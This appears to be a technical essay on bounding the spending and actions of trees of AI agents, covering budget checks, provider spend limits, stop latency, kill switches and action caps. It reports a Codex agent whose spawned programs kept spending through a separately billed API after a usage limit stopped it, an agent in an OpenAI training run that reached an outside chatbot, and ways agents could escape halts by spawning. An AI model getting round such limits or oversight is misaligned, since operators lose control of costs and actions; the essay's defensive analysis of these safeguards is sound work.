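| car-multi | Reported tokens and dollars, agents started | Before each spawn | Yes | One agent or batch; no maximum if failed agents keep restarting (derived) |
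| OpenAI's controller | Dollars for model tokens | Before each call, with a reservation | Within one process (derived) | Zero if prices and token caps hold (derived) |
| *budget*, default | Dollars, tokens | Before each action | Yes | All actions in flight (derived) |
| *budget*, with reservations | Dollars, tokens | Before each action | Yes | Less than one reservation (derived) |

The maximum a tree of agents can spend may differ greatly between enforcement methods. For example, suppose a tree has a $10 budget and 20 agents, each call costs at most $0.50, and each agent's whole job costs at most $4. With correct reservations, the tree spends at most $10. If the software checks recorded spending before each call, the total can approach $20. If it checks only before starting a batch of 20 agents, the total can approach $90, because the batch may start when the tree has already spent almost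 $10.

Lowering the limit by the possible excess, as with the gateways, would not help here, because with a check before each call, the margin for 20 agents would use up the whole $10.

### Why some designs accept overshoot

Docker checks spending between turns so that the check doesn't slow a model's response as it arrives. Everruns also checks after calls to avoid delaying them. According to a comment in car-multi's code, developers should not put a lock around the spending check, because the design already accepts overshoot from work in progress. A lock would not help much anyway unless the software also reserved budget before starting work.

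A better reason than delay to avoid reservations for model calls is that large reservations restrict how many calls can run at once. The delay is small, because checking a shared counter takes far less time than the call itself. If the limit is on an invoice, occasionally exceeding it by a few dollars may be better than refusing useful work.

### Budgets that start over

A budget can also fail because the software loses its record of what the tree of agents has spent. Docker keeps its counters in memory, so restarting its server gives a resumed session a full budget. Anthropic's Agent SDK doesn't count spending from before a session resumed towards the limit, and the command that clears a conversation also resets the budget. According to an automated review of rka-oai's code, a resumed Codex run would start counting from zero.

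By default, LiteLLM deletes a session's spending record after an hour. If the hour starts with the first charge, an agent tree with a $5 budget could spend $40 in eight hours, plus any overshoot in each hour. If each charge restarts the hour, the tree would have to pause for an hour to get a new budget.

For repeated jobs, Anthropic copies the spending limit to each session that a deployment starts. An hourly deployment with a $20 limit can therefore spend $480 a day without any session exceeding its budget.

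A lifetime limit needs a record that survives restarts and that every copy of the software shares. *budget* stores spending under the run's identifier, so a run that resumes after a crash continues with what was left. IETF's *EP Bounded Capabilities* (2026), a draft standard for signed spending permissions, requires such a record across retries, processes and restarts. It calls a signed permission without one "replayable budget metadata", because an agent could present the same permission again after spending the money.

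## A $600 limit and an $812 bill

Even a budget with perfect records can leave out money that an agent spends through channels the budget doesn't track. This happened in July 2026 to a developer who posts on OpenAI's forum as dev112.

### One day in July

dev112's *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (2026) describes a large job of analysing images and videos, which the developer had divided among ten Codex sessions. A ChatGPT subscription covered the sessions up to a usage limit. Each session had instructions to keep working until its share was complete. The instructions ruled out using the ChatGPT website but didn't mention OpenAI's API, which charges for every token.

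Codex stopped one session when it reached the subscription limit, but programs that the agent had started continued the work through the API. On 19 July, these programs made 1,917 requests, which used 62.2 million tokens and cost about $453. OpenAI automatically charged the developer's card three times that day, for a total of $329.25. By the end of July, the developer's organisation had spent $812.47, despite a monthly limit of $600 and alerts at 80% and 100% of that limit.

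The developer discovered the spending on the billing dashboard. Codex's log of its requests didn't include it, because Codex had recorded only that it ran some programs. The programs also ran up charges at Google, so the full cost was more than $453. The developer can't tell how much more, because a production application was using the same Google credential.

The figures come from the developer's billing records, but the order of events is less certain. According to the post, the agent wrote the programs after it reached the limit, but the post's line numbers place the limit message after the programs, at the end of the session's transcript. The session may have reached the limit more than once. The order matters for judging whether the agent was deliberately working around the limit, but in either case API spending never counted toward it.

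### Two separate failures

The subscription limit stopped further use of the subscription, as OpenAI designed it to. The agent could still continue the work through a service that OpenAI billed separately. The limit did not cover that service, so a more accurate subscription counter would not have helped.

The $600 limit covered the API, but enforcement failed and requests continued after spending had passed $600. Proper enforcement would have kept July's bill close to $600 but would not have prevented the incident. The organisation's other spending that month was about $359, so even a perfectly enforced limit would have let the programs spend at least $240.

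dev112 could not see why the setting had failed, and OpenAI closed the thread while it was still reviewing the case. The likely explanation is that the setting only sent notifications. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI added hard spend limits for organisations and projects on 22 July, three days after the programs ran. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a separate switch, labelled "Enforce a hard limit", that makes requests fail once spending reaches the amount entered. OpenAI also assigns every organisation a monthly usage limit of its own, but this was presumably above $812.

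The effect of these settings has changed over time. Willison's *OpenAI: Managing your work in the API platform with Projects* (2024) quotes a statement on the settings page that OpenAI would reject requests once a project had passed its monthly limit. Later, in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, a user noticed that the page still showed an old limit that nobody could edit, and asked whether it had any effect. A participant in *Project limits not being respected* warned that a budget was not a hard cap and admitted to having assumed it was. An operator can test what a setting currently does by entering a very low amount and checking whether requests fail.

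In another case a cap on credit spending did stop the agent, but the cap was far higher than the work was worth. *Codex run consumed 80% pro-plan + $700 through recursive scope churn* describes a Codex agent left working overnight. It accomplished almost nothing and used up the rest of the week's subscription allowance and more than $700 of additional credits before the cap stopped it.

### Which settings refuse requests

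Providers use words like "budget" and "limit" for both settings that block requests and settings that only send an email. The table draws on documentation from OpenAI and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Anthropic's *Rate limits* and Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*.

| Setting | When spending reaches the amount | What it covers | Published delay |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| OpenAI spend alert | Sends a notification | Organisation or project | None given |
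| OpenAI hard spend limit | Refuses requests | Organisation, project or API key | "Not instantaneous" |
| Anthropic spend limit | Refuses requests | Organisation or workspace | None given |
| Google Cloud alerts-only budget | Sends a notification | Depends on the budget | Costs can take over 24 hours to appear |
| Google Cloud spend cap | Refuses new requests | One service in one project | About 10 minutes for the Gemini API |
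| AWS Budgets | Sends a notification and can block new resources | Depends on the budget | Updates 8–12 hours apart |
| AWS spend limit (limited release) | Stops the project's resources | One project | None given |

OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* describes the limit for a single API key, the credential a program uses to identify itself to OpenAI. The ten-minute figure comes from *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026), which announced caps for projects in Google's AI Studio. Customers pay for any usage during the delay.

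Limits that refuse requests can also miss some usage. Anthropic warns that a spend limit on an organisation's default workspace may not count or stop some usage, including Claude Managed Agents sessions. The organisation-wide limit does cover that usage. An operator who set only the workspace limit could therefore repeat the July incident even if every agent ran within Anthropic's products.

Google's caps have a narrower scope, because Google Cloud offers Gemini models through two services and each needs its own cap. Two caps of $300 limit the total to $600 plus any overshoot, while capping only one service leaves the other unlimited. Anyone with the right permission can also lift a cap that has taken effect, so an agent must not have that permission. A lifted cap stays off for the rest of the month unless someone raises its amount.

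Anthropic's limits on extra usage for teams have the same weakness as the post-call checks in agent software. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans* explains that the system calculates a request's cost only after processing it.

On AWS, an ordinary budget does not stop spending unless the customer adds an action to it, such as removing permission to start new machines. AWS warns that if a budget action stops a machine in a group that adjusts its size automatically, the group restarts the machine or launches a replacement. To prevent this, the customer also has to remove the group's permission to launch machines.

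The newer AWS spend limit pauses a whole project and stops its resources. AWS describes the limit as the most a customer will pay for the project in a month, and mentions usage it did not charge for in its rules for reactivating a project. This suggests that AWS covers the cost of any usage over the limit, which would protect the customer's money even if the pause comes late. Covering the cost would not undo anything an agent did before the pause.

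### Spending rate times delay

A limit that refuses requests can act only on the spending it has counted. The bound for gateways that exchange counts therefore applies here too. If r is the highest rate at which a tree of agents can start new spending, and D is the longest time between starting a request and the moment the provider has counted its cost and can refuse others because of it, then

overshoot ≤ r × D.

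The difference is that the provider's billing system determines the delay, so the operator can't shorten it and may not know how long it is.

The table shows the possible overshoot at three spending rates. The lowest is the average rate in the July incident, $453 spread evenly over 24 hours. The middle rate comes from Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, which mentions an agent that set up $6,531 worth of oversized AWS infrastructure in a day in May 2026. The highest is the rate for a tree of 100 agents that each make one request a minute at 24 cents, the average cost of a request in the July incident.

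| Spending | Per hour | 10-minute delay | 12-hour delay | 24-hour delay |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| July incident, daily average | $19 | $3 | $227 | $453 |
| AWS agent, daily average | $272 | $45 | $3,266 | $6,531 |
| Tree of 100 agents | $1,440 | $240 | $17,280 | $34,560 |

With a delay of ten minutes, the tree of 100 agents can run up an $840 bill against a $600 limit. With a delay of 12 hours, the bill could reach $17,880, almost 30 times the limit.

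The averages in the first two rows understate the worst case, because spending usually comes in bursts. One batch of requests in the July incident ran for 65 minutes. If all $453 had been spent in those 65 minutes, a ten-minute delay would have allowed an overshoot of about $70, not $3.

Published update intervals can also be shorter than D. AWS updates its budgets up to three times a day, typically 8 to 12 hours apart, but usage also takes time to appear in the billing data behind them. On another page, AWS promises only to update the billing data at least once a day. A safe estimate of D for AWS Budgets is therefore more than 24 hours.

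Shutting services down automatically after a notification doesn't remove the delay. In *How to trigger GCP budget alerts on daily basis*, a user quotes Google's warning that a program of this kind can't guarantee that spending stays within the budget, because costs may still arrive after the program has stopped everything.

The provider's rate limits can supply a value for r. At its lowest standard tier, Anthropic allows 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that comes to $4 + $4 = $8 a minute, or $80 in ten minutes. The true maximum is higher because cached input costs money but doesn't count toward this rate limit. Other models have separate rate limits, so an agent that can use several models can spend faster.

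Google Cloud recommends setting a cap slightly below the true maximum to allow for the delay. To keep the tree of 100 agents within $600 despite a ten-minute delay, the operator would set the cap at $360. With a 12-hour delay, no cap is low enough, because the agents could overshoot it by $17,280. The operator would have to slow the agents' combined spending to less than $50 an hour.

The formula holds only if spending stops when the provider refuses new requests. Model calls do stop then, apart from those already in progress, but a rented machine keeps costing money until someone turns it off. Google's spend caps don't shut down running machines or delete stored data, so the charges for them continue. If an agent has started machines that cost $272 an hour, they will still cost more than $6,500 a day even after the provider blocks its requests.

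### Exact counting inside a framework

Suppose a framework reserves money correctly and never lets recorded spending exceed its budget B. Let C be the spending that goes through the framework and U the spending that doesn't. The framework guarantees that C ≤ B, but the bill is C + U. Because the framework doesn't limit U, it can't limit the total, even if it counts C exactly.

High coverage in the past doesn't solve this. If 99% of a tree's spending has gone through the framework, U has so far been about 1% of the total. Once the framework starts refusing calls, any further spending adds to U. An agent told to finish its task also has a reason to look for another way to do it. Participants in the forum discussion pointed out that developers value this behaviour in other situations, such as when Codex tries a second way to connect to a code repository after the first one fails.

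Codex's shared token budget, described in the previous section, would have had the same gap, because it counts only responses that Codex receives. A Linux process limit would have counted the programs but not their spending. To cover child processes, a spending limit has to apply at a point that every paid request must pass through. The operator can place the limit at the credential, the network exit or the payment account.

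### At the credential

A provider accepts a request because it carries a valid credential. If the provider enforces a spending limit on that credential, the limit covers every program that uses it, including programs the agent wrote itself. OpenAI's limit for a single API key works this way.

The tree's total is then at most the sum of the limits on all the credentials its agents can reach, plus the overshoot on each. For two credentials, each with a $300 limit and an overshoot of up to $40, the maximum is $680. If any of these credentials has no limit, the total has no limit either. In the July incident, the programs had access to credentials for both OpenAI and Google, so a hard limit at OpenAI would not have limited the charges at Google.

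The simplest protection is therefore to run agents in an environment that contains only the credentials meant for them. The agents also must not be able to create new credentials. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), administrators have been able since September 2026 to disable API key creation and to require new keys to expire after a set time.

An expiry time on a credential also limits spending. If a credential lasts an hour, the agents can't renew it, and the tree can start at most $24 of spending a minute, it can be used to spend at most $1,440. Wiggers describes a three-person agency that received a $14,000 AWS bill for one day after attackers stole its long-lived access keys. Credentials that expired within an hour would have given the attackers much less time.

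The main drawback is the administrative work, because each tree needs its own credentials and someone has to issue, replace and revoke them. If a production application shares a credential with the agents, reaching the limit stops the application too, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them spent the money. Short-lived credentials can also interrupt a long task if the software fails to renew them in time.

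### At the network exit

The operator can also block all outgoing connections from the machines that run the agents, except those through a gateway. The gateway holds the providers' credentials and adds them to the requests it approves, so the agents never have them. It can reserve each call's maximum cost before forwarding the call. Unlike a limit in the provider's billing system, this can prevent overshoot completely, because the gateway doesn't have to wait for billing data.

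One safeguard is to make the credentials work only from the gateway. OpenAI lets customers restrict a project or a whole organisation to approved network addresses. If the gateway's address is the only one approved, a copied key won't work from another machine.

The gateway needs a price for every service it allows. The cost of a request to start a cloud machine depends on how long the machine runs, so the gateway has to reserve enough for a fixed running time and make sure the machine stops by then. Otherwise it has to refuse such requests. A simple firewall can't do this, because it can identify the server a program contacts but can't read the contents of an encrypted request.

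A gateway also takes work to maintain. Every new service needs a rule, and tasks that depend on open web access will fail until someone adds one. If the gateway breaks, all paid work stops. The gateway can't control agents that run on a provider's servers, such as those in OpenAI's hosted multi-agent feature, because their calls to the model never cross the operator's network. It can approve or refuse only the request that starts the tree of agents, so the operator has to rely on the provider's limits for the rest.

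### At the payment account

An account-wide limit covers every credential and program that the provider bills to the account, so the operator doesn't need to know which programs the agents have started, or even which keys exist. The limit doesn't cover other providers, so an agent that can use two providers needs a limit at each.

Prepaid credit can serve as such a limit. According to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits*, requests fail when an organisation has no credit left. Automatic recharging removes the limit by buying more credit whenever the balance runs low, as it did three times in the July incident. With recharging off, the programs could have spent only what was left in the account, plus any charges OpenAI had not yet deducted. A spending limit on the payment card is weaker because it limits what the provider can collect but not what the customer owes.

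An account limit has the disadvantage of affecting everything in the account. If an agent uses up an organisation's monthly limit on the 19th, the organisation's products may stop working until the 1st unless someone raises it. The consequences can be worse when a provider shuts down infrastructure. AWS permanently deletes a paused project's data if the customer takes no action within 90 days of the pause. An optional setting that acts before the limit is reached can also delete a custom version of a model that the customer has trained.

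Giving each tree its own account or project confines the damage. An InfoQ article by Wiggers (2026) recommends a separate AWS account for each agent workload, with rules that forbid large machines and models the workload doesn't need. It also recommends alerts triggered by the request to start a machine rather than by its cost, which may not appear until the next day. Separate accounts mean more administration, and AWS currently allows its new spend limit on at most ten projects.

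Operators can also combine a limit at one of these points with a budget inside the framework. Suppose a tree has a $500 budget with correct reservations, and its only credential has a hard limit of $600. As long as every call goes through the framework, the tree stops at $500. If a program bypasses the framework, the credential's limit covers spending both inside and outside it. With a ten-minute delay and the 100 agents from the earlier example, the bill can reach at most $840, provided the program doesn't spend faster than the agents it came from.

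## Action limits and orders to halt

When a person notices that a tree of agents is doing damage, every agent has to stop, regardless of how much budget remains. How much more damage they do depends on the stop latency, which is the time from an order to halt until the last agent stops acting. Agents can keep doing damage during this time, just as they can keep overspending during a billing delay.

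### What OpenAI can stop in 35 seconds

In OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November 2026, the company explains how it contains its most capable models between training and release. A central system called Control Room can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to a detailed Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the procedure:

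1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to stop.
2. When the job next asks for model output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay arises because the software briefly stores the results of permission checks. The job can keep using the model until a stored permission expires. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

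Control Room also fails closed. If it breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers. This rule applies to all research jobs that use frontier models, and OpenAI is extending it to others. A job's permission lasts only as long as Control Room keeps confirming it, much like a short lease.

Stopping a job at the model has two advantages. It works even if the researchers who wrote the job's program forgot to include a way to stop it. The operator also doesn't have to find every agent, because even a new subagent needs the model. A single order stops all the subagents only if they share the job's identifier. If an agent could start a separate job, that job would need its own order.

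The 35 seconds run from the order to halt until the model stops producing output. OpenAI's *Control Room* counts from the decision to intervene, so the time needed to notice a problem is extra.

The figure also leaves out programs the agents have already started. A script that deletes files needs no further output from the model, so it can keep running until someone shuts down the machine or sandbox it runs in. OpenAI's research sandboxes have no internet access, which limits what such a script can reach, but a suspected gap in that isolation is one of the main reasons to order a halt.

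OpenAI gives the 35-second figure only for research. Before a public release, its staff also use new models for everyday work, with access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. The figure does not cover that use, or OpenAI's public services, which have separate procedures for taking a model offline.

### How many actions fit into the delay

If N agents each take a actions per second and the last one stops L seconds after the order, they take at most N × a × L actions in that time. For 200 agents that each act once every two seconds, a stop latency of 35 seconds allows

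200 × 0.5 × 35 = 3,500 actions.

日本時事新聞 mentions an OpenAI research project in which 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. At the same pace, a tree of that size could take 175,000 actions.

These totals assume that every agent continues for the full 35 seconds. If the stored permissions ran out at evenly spaced times, the average agent would continue for half as long, and 200 agents would take about 1,750 actions. But one response from a model can contain several commands, which the agent's software may still carry out after the model stops. If each agent has up to q commands waiting, the bound rises to N × (a × L + q). Five waiting commands per agent would add 1,000 actions to the 3,500.

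The total grows much faster if agents keep starting subagents. If their number doubles every T seconds, there are N × 2^(t/T) agents after t seconds. Adding up their actions over the whole delay gives

N × a × T / ln 2 × (2^(L/T) − 1),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With 200 agents at the start and a doubling every 10 seconds, the result is about 14,900 actions, and about 2,260 agents are running by the end.

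The operator should therefore freeze spawning first. The table shows the same tree with the freeze taking effect at different times.

| Spawning stops | Agents running at 35 seconds | Actions after the order |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Immediately | 200 | 3,500 |
| After 5 seconds | 283 | 4,840 |
| After 10 seconds | 400 | 6,440 |
| After 20 seconds | 800 | 10,330 |
| After 35 seconds | 2,263 | 14,880 |

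A freeze also prevents agents from escaping a halt that stops them one at a time. Suppose the software lists all 200 agents and stops each in turn. If each agent starts another before the software stops it, 200 new agents will be running that are not on the list, and a second pass has the same problem.

Freezing spawning does little harm, because an agent that can't start a subagent can usually do the work itself or wait. The software can therefore freeze spawning at the first alert, before anyone has decided whether to halt the tree. On Linux, setting pids.max to zero freezes spawning for the commands that agents run. The counter that admits subagents needs a similar setting.

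### The time before the order

Agents also act before anyone notices a problem and while people are still discussing it. If D is the time from the first harmful action to the order to halt, and the tree's size stays constant, the tree can take N × a × (D + L) actions.

In an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026, D was far longer than 35 seconds. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

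The agent was therefore active for about 162 minutes after its first query. In that time, the tree of 200 agents in the example would take 972,000 actions. Control Room, which OpenAI announced seven weeks later, could make the final step of such a response much faster, but it could not shorten the 12 minutes before the alert.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets targets for the earlier steps. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers.

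If detection and review take an hour and the stop takes 35 seconds, the 200 agents could take 363,500 actions, 99% of them before the order to halt. Stopping the agents instantly after the order would prevent 3,500 actions, while halving the review time would prevent 90,000.

According to 凤凰网, the monitoring system can also pause a job automatically if the risk seems high enough. This avoids waiting for a review, but it also interrupts some harmless jobs. These mistakes do little harm if the pause preserves the agents' work, so it makes sense to let software pause a tree of agents and let a person decide whether to end it.

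The delay can be longer if the order has to come from outside the company. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall asks who would decide to use an emergency stop. Stan describes two competing bills in the US Congress. One would let the Homeland Security secretary order that a dangerous system be slowed or shut down, while the other would leave control of the emergency stop with the companies.

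Whoever gives the order needs to know what to stop. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026) lists questions to answer first, including where the incident comes from, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that intervention. An operator can answer most of these in advance by recording which machines and credentials each tree uses and who can shut them off. Otherwise, the time spent finding the answers adds to D.

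### Four ways to stop a tree

The most obvious method is for each agent to pass a stop message to its children. This is slow in a deep tree, because each generation waits for the one above it. In the 781-agent tree from earlier, suppose the root stops at once and every other agent checks for messages every ten seconds. The 625 agents in the fourth generation could continue for up to 40 seconds. If each agent takes one action every two seconds, the tree could take up to 14,650 actions after the order. If the software sent the message to every agent directly, the maximum would be 3,900.

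Messages also fail when an agent has crashed, because its children never receive the order. The program that runs each agent should handle the message, because a model that reads "stop" in its conversation may finish its current task first.

Linux offers a more forceful method for agents that run on the operator's machines. Writing 1 to a control group's cgroup.kill file kills every process in that group and in all the groups below it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2*, this also handles processes that are forking at that moment, so a fork bomb can't escape by creating new processes. The method also kills processes whose parents have died, because they remain in their group.

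But cgroup.kill works on only one machine, so an operator has to use it separately on each machine. It also misses work that an agent has handed to a program outside the group. For example, an agent may use the machine's scheduler to run a script every night, or a container service to start a container. Both programs start these processes in separate groups.

Revoking agents' credentials blocks them from the services that require those credentials, wherever the agents run. The operator sends the order to the service, so an agent can't avoid it by losing contact with its parent or the operator. The service might not cancel requests it has already accepted, such as an email scheduled for the next morning. Revocation also doesn't prevent actions that need no credential, such as deleting files on the agent's own machine.

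Some services accept a signed temporary credential without asking its issuer whether it is still valid. Such a credential keeps working until it expires. If it lasts an hour and the operator orders a halt one minute after issuing it, the agents can keep using it for another 59 minutes. At 100 actions a second, that allows 354,000 actions.

A controller can halt a tree of agents without sending an order if the agents' permissions expire unless renewed. For example, if each permission lasts 30 seconds and the controller renews it every 10, the controller can halt the tree by no longer renewing. This also stops agents whose parents are no longer running and agents that have lost their connection. The controller has to decide whether to renew, since an agent that could renew its own permission would never have to stop.

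Shorter permissions reduce the stop latency but cause more accidental stops. With permissions that last one second, a network fault of two seconds would halt the whole tree. As with the leases on budgets, something other than the agent has to check when permissions expire. For local actions, this can be a small program on each machine that uses cgroup.kill when renewals stop arriving. The machine then stops its own agents even if the operator can't reach it.

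| Method | Stops an agent whose parent has died? | Stops an agent that has lost contact with the operator? | What can continue |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Messages from parent to child | No | No | Every agent below a break in the chain |
| cgroup.kill | Yes | Only if a program on its machine gives the command | Agents on other machines, work outside the group |
| Revoking credentials | Yes | Yes, if the operator can reach the service | Local actions, requests already accepted |
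| Expiring permissions | Yes | Yes | Actions that nothing checks |
| Refusing model output | Yes | Yes | Programs already started |

Each method leaves something running, so an operator should combine them. The operator can first freeze spawning, then refuse new model calls and actions, kill the processes, revoke the credentials and wait for any remaining permissions to expire. Termination detection can then confirm that the agents it covers have stopped.

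A sudden stop can itself cause damage. If an agent is moving records from one database to another, killing it halfway may leave some records in both and others in neither. Ji and colleagues point out that a broader stop causes more collateral damage, so cutting the power to a data centre disrupts much more than cutting the power to one chip. Refusing new actions while letting short ones finish is often safer than killing every process immediately, but it lengthens the stop latency by the duration of the longest action the operator allows to finish.

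### Why an action is harder to settle than a payment

Actions, like processes, are easier to count than dollars, but the software needs a definition of one action. A single command can delete one file or ten thousand, and a single email can go to one person or a whole customer list. To limit harm, a cap should apply to the number of files deleted or recipients reached wherever the software can determine these numbers in advance.

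If a tree of agents overspends by $12, a refund or a smaller budget the next month makes up for it, but no later ledger entry can unsend an email. The system can safely return the unused part of a reservation to a budget, but it can return a reserved action to an action limit only if the action certainly never happened.

An operator can make some actions reversible for a while by delaying their final effect. Outgoing emails can wait in a queue, and deleted files can stay in a recycling folder. If this holding period is at least D + L, someone can still cancel every harmful action when the tree stops. With an hour for detection and review and a 35-second stop, a holding period of 61 minutes is enough. The agents must not be able to empty the queue or the folder. One drawback is that useful emails are delayed too.

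If an agent resends a payment because the confirmation got lost, the recipient may be paid twice, while a counter of confirmed actions shows only one payment. The counter should therefore include every attempt, which keeps the number of payments within the cap but doesn't prevent duplicates. To prevent those, the agent can attach a unique number to the payment, and the service can ignore a second request with the same number. Many payment services support this, but ordinary email and most commands do not.

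Repetition is also a danger when the operator restarts a halted tree from a save. If the save was made ten minutes before the halt, the agents may repeat everything they did in those ten minutes. Before restarting, the operator needs a record of the actions completed since the save.

### Harm that adds up and harm from a single act

A cap on actions works well when harm accumulates in small pieces. If each action can cause at most h in harm and the cap is K, the total harm is at most K × h. For example, if a mistaken email costs at most $20 to put right, a cap of 100 emails limits the damage to $2,000.

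The same formula is useless if one action can destroy a company's only copy of its database. Then h is the value of the whole database, and even a cap of one action is too high. The operator has to block that type of action, require a person's approval for it, or keep a backup that the agents can't reach. The backup reduces h, so it helps even if the other safeguards fail.

Caps can still reduce the probability of a disaster that needs only one act. If each irreversible action has at most a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, a cap of 50 such actions keeps the total chance at or below 0.5%. Wang's theorem uses this sum, which depends on someone knowing a reliable maximum probability for each action. The 0.5% limit also applies to each tree separately, so an operator who runs 200 such trees could expect up to one disaster.

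A short sequence of individually harmless actions can cause harm. Opening a customer list, compressing a file and uploading a file are each routine, but together they can leak the list, and a cap of 100 actions would allow all three. OpenAI notes that many safety controls for AI assistants evaluate individual actions, and argues for considering whole sequences as well. A counter can't detect a harmful sequence because it adds the same amount for each action, whatever came before.

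### Can caps contain autonomous agents?

Researchers who favour caps see them as more than a way to control costs. *Bounded Agents* proposes a ceiling on irreversible effects, and Wang's theorem bounds the probability of catastrophe for an agent tree of any shape. Neither method requires predicting what the agents will try to do. A cap also takes effect when nobody is watching, unlike an order to halt.

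A tree of up to 100 active agents that each act once every two seconds can take 181,750 actions if detecting a problem, reviewing it and stopping the agents takes an hour and 35 seconds. At that rate, a lifetime cap of 20,000 actions would stop the tree in less than seven minutes, before OpenAI's targets would require an alert. An order to halt is still useful for harm that someone notices in the first few minutes.

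However, a cap has to allow enough actions for useful work. If 10,000 agents on a mathematics problem each need 100 actions, the cap must be at least a million, and a million actions can do a great deal of harm. A low cap interferes less with small tasks. In Ye and Tan's experiment, agents limited to fewer attempts solved nearly as many programming problems as agents allowed more.

One solution for larger jobs is to raise the cap in stages. A tree could start with 1,000 actions and need a person's approval for more each time it runs out. A job of 100,000 actions would need 99 further approvals of 1,000 each, and people would probably soon approve them without looking. If each grant were twice the size of the previous one, six approvals would be enough, but the sixth would permit 64,000 actions without another review.

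Spending caps also contain agents less tightly as prices fall. If the price of a model call halves, a $100 budget buys twice as many calls, whereas a cap on actions still allows the same number of actions.

The objection that a single action can do all the harm is harder to answer. Supporters can reply that operators should cap each type of action separately, with a cap of zero on the most dangerous types unless a person approves. That works for a single-purpose tool, such as one that sends payments, but works poorly for a tool that runs arbitrary commands, because software can't always determine what a command will do before running it. An operator who wants reliable caps on dangerous actions therefore has to give agents narrower tools, which reduces what the agents can do.

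Other experts doubt that anyone could reliably stop an advanced AI system. Stan reports that large models run in data centres around the world, that engineers have designed these to keep working if any one part fails, and that a company may not control all of them. In *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Smith (2026) calls the kill switch dead but does not say the same of containment. Ji and colleagues are less pessimistic and argue that different incidents need different switches. Blocking an account may be enough to stop a person misusing a commercial model, but stopping an agent that has left its operator's systems unnoticed may require several broader interventions by different companies.

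These doubts apply less to an ordinary tree of agents, whose operator chooses the machines, tools and credentials before it starts. The operator can route every action through a counter and make every permission expire. Once an agent runs on someone else's machines with credentials the operator didn't issue, the operator's caps no longer apply to it, and only the owners of those machines and the services it uses can stop it.

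OpenAI doesn't rely on limits alone either. According to 日本時事新聞, the company concluded from a security breach in July that isolation alone can't contain highly capable models. It also considers alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) too unreliable to prevent harm on its own. During research, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. After release, when models need wide access to be useful, it relies more on alignment and on automatic checks that block dangerous requests.
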